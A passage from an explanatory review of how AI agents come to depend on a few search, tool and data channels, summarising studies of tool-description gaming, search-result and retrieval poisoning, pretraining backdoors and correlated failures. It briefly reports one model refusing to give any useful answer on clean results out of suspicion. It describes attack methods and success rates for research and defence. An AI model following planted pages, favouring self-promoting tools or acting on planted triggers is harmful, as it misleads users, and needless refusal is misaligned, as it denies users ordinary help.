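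Quality probably justifies some of the concentration. In Yang's news data, OpenAI's models had by far the most concentrated citations, but they also cited the highest proportion of outlets that independent raters consider reliable, at 96.2%, compared with 89.7% for Perplexity. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16% of those it could read. They report that the 25 most-cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Their table implies at least 4.3%, but that is still far below those sites' 23.8% share of citations. A system that spread its citations more evenly across sites would probably cite more flagged pages.

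None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning caused the concentration. Yang writes that an observational study can't pinpoint the causes, and the experiments above tested models only after training. Yang's data suggest that rewarding models for answers users prefer would have little direct effect. When users chose between two answers that both cited news, their choices had no significant link to the quality or political leaning of the outlets. A proper test would compare the sites the same model cites before and after reinforcement learning, using the same search provider.

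### Being cited and shaping the answer

A site's share of citations doesn't measure how much an AI search system relies on it. A model can cite a page for a sentence it would have written anyway, or draw on a page without citing it. In the study by Chen and Koudas, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user hadn't named, no cited page supported the mention 46% of the time.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) tries to estimate each cited page's influence on an answer from the answer's text. A page scores higher if the answer refers to it repeatedly, early and in many paragraphs, and if the answer's wording resembles the page's. ChatGPT cited fewer pages per question than Perplexity (6.9 versus 16.4), but the pages it cited had a higher average score (0.27 versus 0.06). By this measure, encyclopedia pages had about three times the influence of news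 pages.

The score is only a rough guide. Each source gets more room in an answer with seven sources than in one with 16. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the model needed the page, since it may have learned the same facts in training or found them on another site.

The marker phrases that Liu and colleagues planted give stronger evidence of reliance because they didn't exist before the researchers published them. After Doubao first cited an article about the invented concept, 86% of its later answers cited such an article and 66% contained a marker. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its later answers, but none of those answers contained a marker. Citation counts alone would have suggested that both systems relied on the articles to some extent.

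Measuring reliance on an established site would take an experiment like the earlier one that altered tools' replies. The researcher would save the search results for a set of questions, change one fact on one site's page, and have the model answer many times with each version. Reliance is the difference between the two versions in how often the answers contain the altered fact. The researcher needs to save the results because searches vary so much. Schulte and colleagues repeated identical questions within 24 hours and found that, on average, 32% to 43% of the sources cited in either of two runs appeared in both.

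The researcher would also have to account for copies. If five sites carry the same news agency report, changing the copies one at a time may not change the answer, and the model will seem not to rely on any of them. Changing all five at once would show how much the model relies on the agency.

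## Manipulation and data poisoning of a dominant channel

If many of an agent's answers depend on one news agency, anyone who can change the agency's reports can change those answers. An attacker can exploit this dependence in three ways: by getting a channel chosen more often than its quality justifies, by corrupting what a popular channel returns, or by shaping the model's preferences through its training data. A channel can also become harmful without an attacker if its owner, incentives or quality change after an agent has come to trust it.

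False database entries and rival tools with more flattering descriptions need separate defences, because checking the entries does nothing about the descriptions, and vice versa.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models and some training experiments on small models. None of these studies used reinforcement learning to make an agent depend on one channel and then attacked that channel. In the search experiments, the agents depended on a single search tool because the researchers gave them no other.

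### Getting a channel chosen

A tool's provider supplies the description that an agent sees. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this description affects which tool a model chooses. They gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing but had different descriptions, and presented each pair in both orders because models favour the tool that comes first.

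Adding one sentence of self-praise to a tool's description led models to choose it in most calls. Across ten finished models, the average rate of correct use was 81.8% for the edited tool and 7.3% for the original. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 87.2% and zero. A developer who tracked only task success would have missed such a shift, since GPT-4.1 completed 80.6% of the tasks when one tool had a heavily edited description and 81.0% when the two tools were identical.

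The advantage mostly disappears when both providers exaggerate. When a tool with one boastful sentence competed with a tool that combined several kinds of edit, the rates were 36.8% and 38.3%. An honest provider whose competitors exaggerate has to do the same or lose most of its calls.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five-tool groups like those Blankenstein and colleagues used. A language model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description, guided by how often an agent picked each version. The tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 81.6% with a DeepSeek model, but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1. At 81.6%, the effective number of tools is at most 2.1, compared with 5 for an even split. On five of the six models, a fixed passage of self-praise worked better than the rewriting, so this kind of manipulation takes little skill.

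Website names can similarly affect which search results an agent selects. *Source Preference in the Wild* gave 12 finished models pairs of results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided, and then swapped the source labels. On shopping tasks, the models chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred label.

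This preference can outweigh quality. In ordinary searches, the researchers compared items that differed by one requirement and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. The agent typically chose the worse item in 68% of these cases when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. When the sites were reversed, the agent chose the worse item in 2% of cases.

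An impostor could exploit an agent's preference for known sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models often treated a source's web address or social media name much like its brand name, as long as the two looked alike. Asking the models to ignore their source preferences mostly didn't work. A preference for known names can still be sensible when an agent can't check the content. For example, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for computer vision papers.

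Giving an agent the facts it would otherwise guess from a source's name can weaken its preference for that source. When product listings omitted the price, some models assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested five models. Telling them that the source had no bearing on price changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points, but showing the same price for both products reduced selection of the preferred shop by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

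Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing tool descriptions and filtering out unusual wording made agents choose more evenly among tools. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because a description may not match what the tool does. They propose giving agents trustworthy records of how each tool has behaved, perhaps collected by a third party. Those records would then be another channel that many agents rely on, and providers would have a reason to manipulate them.

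### Corrupting what the channel returns

Early research on this problem studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant texts in a database and adds them to the model's prompt. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 texts. On one set of questions, the system then gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection, because the model read only the few texts retrieved for each question. Paraphrasing and filtering out unusual wording weren't enough to stop the attack.

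*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later pointed out that attacks like this work only when the system retrieves more false texts than correct ones. This suggests that reading more sources could protect an agent, but later tests of search agents showed that a single bad page can be enough to mislead them.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 test cases covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and instructions hidden in web pages. In each case, the agent received a harmless question, and the researchers added one unreliable page to the genuine search results, which numbered five by default. They tested 17 models and three ways of organising the search.

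GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when it received one batch of search results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could call the search tool itself, and to 57.4% in a system that splits up a question and searches in several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of cases when it called the search tool itself.

These figures don't estimate how often search agents fail in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases in which the bad page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also set the cases after the models' training data ended, so the genuine pages may have said nothing about the false claim, in which case a single false page would outnumber any that contradicted it.

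More searching reduced the risk. With a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 74.3% of cases when it could stop early, and in 36.7% when the researchers made it use all nine. However, they planted the bad page only in the first search, so the later searches returned genuine results, whereas an attacker who controlled the search provider could corrupt the results of all nine.

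Warning the agents about unreliable websites did little. A separate filter cut the rate of unsafe answers roughly in half, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had often accepted bad pages when acting as the agent. It could recognise some bad pages when that was its only task, but often failed to use this ability while answering a question.

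### How often agents endorse a planted claim

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's final answer recommends a product or service that an attacker is promoting. It used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, making 308 cases per model. In the manipulated cases, planted pages replaced one or three of up to ten results.

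The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against five of the 13 models. The overall percentage also includes attacks that used hidden text or misleading page summaries, which rarely worked.

| Model | Overall | One page posing as an authority | Three pages that seem to agree independently | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
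| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Planted pages were much more effective when several appeared to agree. In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, pages designed to suggest independent agreement succeeded 39% of the time when one was planted, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single authority page made no clear difference, and neither did a page's position in the results. The model was influenced by the number of distinct sources without establishing that they were independent. An agent that cross-checks pages within one search provider's results can therefore become more confident in a false claim, because one attacker may have written all the pages that support it.

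The two most robust models seem to have resisted the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and used the other pages to answer. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on its existing knowledge. Relying less on search protects an agent from false pages but can also keep it from learning about recent events.

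Suspicion can also make an agent less useful. In a smaller test about add-ons for the AI assistant OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, even though the search results were clean. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten, but when the researchers planted pages promoting invented add-ons, it recommended those add-ons in all ten cases.

A defensive prompt about checking sources helped but didn't solve the problem. It lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7.

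### Shaping preferences through training data

Training can create a favourite source even when every comparison in the data is honest. *Source Preference in the Wild* trained three small models to prefer the better product in each of 5,000 pairs. The products carried the names of invented shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name appeared on the better product in half the pairs, they chose it about half the time.

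An attacker who could influence which products went into the comparisons could therefore plant a preference without falsifying any judgements. Balanced data also reduced an existing preference for Amazon, which the models chose over three other shops 54% to 63% of the time before this training and 50% to 52% of the time after it.

Attackers can also target pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns from a huge collection of web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that outsiders add to websites, such as comments. It estimates that text an attacker tries to add to a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Attempts can fail because the page doesn't accept comments or the developer's filters remove the text.

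Graf and colleagues mixed text favouring one brand over another into the training data of small models. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. Ordinary instruction training removed most of this effect, leaving the two models at 54.0% and 51.3%, but it removed less of the effect in the smallest models.

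Planted behaviour can be much more persistent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a rule that made an agent carry out an attacker's command when a certain kind of text appeared in its input. The planted documents again made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a model with four billion parameters, the rule survived clean instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning. After this training, the agent carried out the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Standard capability tests did not reveal the problem.

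The difference may arise because ordinary instruction training affects how a model compares things in general but may never present the rare situation that triggers a planted rule. The studies also used different measures, and a count of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts will be higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Neither study planted a preference for a tool or search provider, although Blankenstein and colleagues' earlier experiment showed that repeated exposure in pretraining text can raise a tool's share.

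Later reinforcement learning could amplify even a weak planted preference. In the earlier example with two equally good channels, training turned a lead of 30% to 20% into 82% to 17%. An attacker might therefore need to influence only the starting probabilities, without tampering with the rewards. None of these experiments tested a planted preference followed by reinforcement learning.

Poisoning a larger model may not require proportionally more planted text. Graf and colleagues report that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, regardless of model or dataset size.

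Governments can also influence models by controlling the media, whether or not they intend to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This cross-country result is only a correlation, but they combine it with other studies to argue that the training data are a cause.

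### When a trusted channel changes

An agent can keep using a channel after the reasons for trusting it no longer hold, as in the earlier example of the outdated news archive. For instance, a search provider might give the best results during training, then start selling placement in its answers.

There is little direct evidence on how agents respond to such a change, but there is evidence that sources do change. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that outsiders can buy expired web addresses that training datasets still refer to, and then control what appears there. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that, among state media pages in English-language web crawls, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Outlets may have lost their independence, or controlled outlets may have published more pages, so the figure doesn't show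 how often a trusted outlet changed.

An owner can also introduce false information selectively. Suppose a channel is right 90% of the time, and its new owner starts giving false answers on one topic that makes up 2% of questions. Overall accuracy falls only to 88.2%. A developer checking a random sample would need about 1,300 answers for that drop to equal two standard errors. Checking the affected topic separately would reveal the problem much faster, since at 90% accuracy, three wrong answers in a row would happen only once in a thousand tries.

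### Whether more channels make an agent safer

Using more channels can make an agent less safe if it believes all of them. Suppose each channel has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A compromised channel always gives the attacker's answer, and the others are always right. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | Chance of a false answer | Chance of no answer |
|---|---|---|
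| One channel | 5% | 0% |
| One of three channels, chosen at random for each question | 5% | 0% |
| Three channels, believing a false answer from any of them | 14.3% | 0% |
| Three channels with a majority vote | 0.7% | 0% |
| Three channels, answering only if all agree | 0.01% | 14.3% |

If each of three channels independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. A majority vote fails only if at least two are compromised, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. Using three channels therefore carries about three times the risk of using one if the agent doesn't cross-check them, but about a seventh of the risk if it does. Choosing a channel at random spreads the damage over different questions but doesn't reduce the average risk.

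Requiring all three channels to agree almost eliminates false answers, but an attacker who controls any one of them can then stop the agent from answering. A majority vote prevents this unless the attacker controls two.

Real agents fall somewhere between believing every channel and following the majority. Suppose an agent always gives the false answer when at least two of its three channels are compromised, and sometimes when only one is. Three channels are then safer than one only if the agent believes a single compromised channel less than about 32% of the time.

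The search experiments suggest that models fall on both sides of this line. In Chen and colleagues' study, one page posing as an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. In Dong and colleagues' study, one bad page misled GPT-4.1-mini in more than half of cases under all three ways of organising the search. These figures are only a rough guide because the planted pages were mixed with results from one search provider rather than coming from a separate channel.

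All of these calculations depend on the compromises being independent, which they won't be if the channels share a supplier or an underlying source.

### The case for one well-defended channel

A single channel can be safer than several weak ones if its owner protects it well. Suppose a carefully maintained database has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. That is lower than the 0.7% chance that at least two of three channels are compromised, and so control a majority vote, when each has a 5% risk.

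Combining the database with weaker channels can lower or raise the risk of a false answer. In a majority vote between the database and two channels with a 5% risk each, the risk falls to 0.3%. If the two extra channels have a 10% risk each, it rises to 1.1%, because they can outvote the database with a false answer too often. The vote is safer than the database alone only if each extra channel has a risk below about 6.6%. An agent could still use weaker channels to flag a suspect answer without letting them overrule the database.

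Concentrating on one channel also has practical advantages, since a team with limited time can inspect one source more thoroughly than ten. Dong and colleagues point out that developers can audit and correct a curated collection of texts, but they don't control the open web or how search engines rank it. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the web pages with comments that they identified ran on WordPress, so better protection in WordPress could reduce the risk on many sites at once.

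Attackers can poison even a curated collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and their own attack needed only a few poisoned texts per question.

The probability of compromise also depends on how much an attacker stands to gain. Waight and colleagues argue that states and powerful institutions now have a greater incentive to use media control to shape what models write. An attacker gets a larger return for the same effort from a channel that many agents rely on, so a risk estimate made when few agents used the channel may later be too low.

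Suppose an attacker gains $2 for each agent misled. If a million agents rely on one well-defended channel that costs $1 million to compromise, a successful attack brings in $2 million. The attack would lose money only if fewer than 500,000 agents relied on the channel. If the million agents were instead divided equally among 50 weaker channels that cost $100,000 each to compromise, each attack would bring in only $40,000 and lose money. This protection depends on different agents using different channels. If all million used the same three weak channels and took a majority vote, an attacker could mislead them all by compromising two, for $200,000.

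## Correlated failure when many agents share a channel

An ordinary fault in a shared channel can mislead many agents at once, just as an attacker can. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing.

Suppose a hundred agents each do one task, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 5 fail, give or take 2, and the chance that more than ten fail is about 1%. Now suppose they fail only when a channel they all share fails, which happens 5% of the time. Usually no agent fails, but one time in 20 all hundred do. Both cases average 5 failures, so a developer who tests one agent at a time can't tell them apart.

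The difference is in the spread. If n agents each fail with probability p, and r is the average correlation between their failures, the variance of the number of failures is

n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

| | Independent (r = 0) | Slightly correlated (r = 0.1) | One shared channel (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 7.2 | 21.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation, because a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and each pair adds a little.

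Whether this matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If staff can redo 20 failed tasks by hand, they will almost never fall behind when failures are independent, but with the shared channel they will have 80 tasks left over one time in 20. If a project is useless unless all hundred tasks succeed, the shared channel is much better, because the project succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 0.6% when failures are independent.

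### Counting independent sources

The same variance gives the earlier formula, in which n dependent sources are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five sources with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

The formula doesn't determine how well a vote among the sources works. If five sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five copy the same answer on a random half of the questions, r is 0.5 and the vote is wrong 5.4% of the time. If the correlation instead comes from some questions being harder than others, the vote can be wrong 8.4% of the time at the same r (assuming difficulty follows a beta distribution).

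Users often can't see that their channels share a search index, an original report or an underlying model. An orchestrator that favours its own model family can give several subagents the same model without anyone planning it. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three monitoring agents from one model family all mistake a brief timeout for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment.

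Sharing an index can make search tools much more likely to fail together. Suppose two tools each fail on 5% of questions, and gaps in their shared index cause four of those five percentage points. Both then fail on about 4% of questions, 16 times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.79, which makes the two tools equivalent to about 1.1 independent sources.

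### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

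Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from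 both universities, so physical separation hadn't prevented them.

Voting would still have cut failures by a factor of about 19. The published counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 cases per million, compared with 702 for an average single program. A designer who assumed independent failures would have expected about 1 case per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

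Knight and Leveson stress that their result applies to one small program and might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that they misdescribed it. The method has recently attracted new interest because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. The experiment is only an analogy for agents, but it shows that people who work separately can make the same subtle mistakes.

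### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

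Models from the same company shared more errors than others, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. The researchers also found a possible case of hidden sharing between a model from Google and one from the company Writer. The two models were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

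These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine finished models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

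The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared errors may not be clear mistakes, because the correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. But the effective number was also about 2 when the same models compared pairs of responses in a different benchmark.

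Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked finished models to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
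| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A developer who replaces three copies of one model with these three therefore gets less protection than three independent models would provide.

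But joint failures can be uncommon even when failures are highly correlated. The averages in the table imply that two of these three models are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 16% for two of the open-weight models. The larger, mixed panel had more than twice the effective number of judges but was slightly less accurate. An agent's developer should therefore check how often channels fail together as well as how correlated their failures are.

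Hossain and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning makes models share more errors. They used group-relative training on three open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. After training, the average error correlation among the six judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The models had no tools and no choice of channels, so this result doesn't show what happens when many agents learn to use the same source.

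Differences in what models write can be a poor guide to whether they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared open-ended answers from 38 finished models in two ways. One measured whether the answers had similar meanings. The other measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. The more space this saves, the more patterns the answers share in their wording.

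They then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The figure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were compared by similarity of meaning instead, the figures were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The study doesn't show that making models write differently would make them fail independently.

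Most of these models answered questions without tools. Some evidence from agents comes from a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, summarised in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026). In a system where three agents triaged cases, joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents' errors were independent, and 57.2% of errors occurred when the agents agreed. Someone who reviewed only the cases where the agents disagreed would have missed most of the errors.

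### When everyone uses one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when it works as intended.

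In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own judgement or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. In a small example, one of three candidates is strong. A firm's own judgement ranks this candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. For the algorithm, the figures are 65%, 22% and 13%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

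| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.7% | 43.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 43.5% chance of hiring the strong candidate, less than the 44.5% they would have if both used their own judgement. When the algorithm ranks the strong candidate third, neither firm hires them. When the firms judge separately, the second often hires the strong candidate after the first has passed them over.

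This result depends on competition, since the two firms can't both hire the same person. It could apply to agents that bid for the same goods or book the same appointments. It doesn't apply to agents that answer separate users' questions, because they can all give the same right answer. The harm may also be limited. In a different model of a hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

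Average results can also hide who bears the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines whether monoculture leads to the same people getting bad outcomes everywhere. If ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of applicants and their errors are independent, almost no one is wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten use one algorithm, the same 5% are rejected by every lender, although each lender's error rate is unchanged.

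Kim and colleagues simulated correlated failure in hiring, using real résumés and already trained language models. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and ranking, 75% would get none. The 20% isn't an error rate, since some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

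Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers have more choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion. With AI agents, the excluded party could be a small publisher whose site is missing from a shared search index, so none of the agents that use the index will find it.

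### Models that read one another's output

Sources that start out independent can become more alike if they learn from one another. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three small, already trained models from American, Chinese and French companies. A shared pool of text, which stood in for the internet, began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin and added one of them to the pool.

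The models' answers converged even though their weights never changed. A combined measure of the distance between their average answers fell from about 20 to about 5. At first, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, and another stressed adoption by large companies. By the end, all three predicted wider adoption along with "market volatility and security concerns", in nearly the same words. At that point, the models had written about 90% of the posts in the pool.

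The simulation's design makes it hard to tell why the answers converged. Each model read about ten posts at the start and nearly a hundred at the end. Larger samples from the same pool resemble one another more, so the answers might have converged somewhat even if people had written all the posts. The simulation also covered only one question and, unlike the real web, added no new human posts.

Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, and they didn't measure whether the answers were true. But an agent that found these three answers on three websites could mistake them for independent confirmation. If one model's mistake had spread through the pool, checking its answer against the other two wouldn't have revealed it.

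### Channels that stop and channels that go wrong

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare disrupted many websites and online services at once, including ChatGPT, the video service Sora, and reportedly Claude. Cloudflare's network serves about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that helps the network recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sends this file to all its machines every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic and caused it to crash.

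The same file caused a different failure on the older version of Cloudflare's software. That version kept running and showed no errors, but it gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block automated traffic would have blocked many real people.

An agent can notice an outage more easily than a false result. If a search tool returns an error, the agent can try another tool or tell the user that it couldn't find an answer. If the tool returns a false result in the usual format, the agent may have no reason to do either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced faults into messages between agents over 29,000 runs, in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. An agent that can use only one channel can't finish its task during an outage, but it can report the problem. If many agents share a channel that returns false results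 without any sign of error, they can all confidently give false answers.

Simultaneous failures don't prove a common cause. During the Cloudflare outage, the company's status page also went down. The page ran on separate infrastructure and the timing was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect an attack. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", while OpenAI blamed a routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared cause but noted that a dependency not shown on the public status pages could have been involved. Whatever the cause, a company that used one of these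 services as a backup for another could have lost both.

### Why sharing can still be better

In the hundred-agent example, a shared channel fails as often as separate ones. In practice, the owner of a shared channel may notice and repair faults sooner. Cloudflare's engineers replaced the bad file with an earlier version and restarted the software, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. If thousands of websites had each run their own faulty copy, each site's team would have had to find the problem itself.

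People can find a fault much sooner when agents share a source. Suppose each of a hundred agents gives ten answers a day, and people check 1% of all answers. If a fault makes every answer from a source wrong, the agents using it will give about 100 wrong answers on average before someone checks one. That takes about a tenth of a day if all the agents share the source, but ten days if each agent has its own. A hundred separate sources will also develop a hundred times as many faults as one equally reliable shared source.

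| Time to repair a fault once found | Wrong answers with one shared source | Wrong answers with 100 separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 100 | 10,000 |
| One day | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The table shows the number of wrong answers over a period in which each source develops one fault. Sharing one source reduces the total by a factor of a hundred if repair is immediate and by a factor of ten if it takes a day. The worst day is still worse with a shared source, because all hundred agents are wrong at once until someone repairs it.

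The owner's ability to update every machine quickly also lets faults spread quickly. Cloudflare needs to distribute its file within minutes because attackers change their methods fast, and that speed let the faulty version reach the whole network. The speed also made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had received the change at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again.

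The calculation also assumes that the checker can recognize a wrong answer. If the checker asks a second agent that uses the same channel, both agents will give the same false answer and the checker will miss the error. The hundred agents could then keep giving wrong answers for months, even if the owner would fix the fault quickly once someone reported it.

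## Ways to keep several channels in use and check them against each other

A developer can try to change which channels an agent calls, how much a missing or false reply affects its answer, or how often its channels fail together. Changing one of these may not change the others. An agent that spreads its calls evenly may still accept every reply without checking it, and one that compares three replies gains little if all three come from the same database.

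### Keeping neglected channels in use

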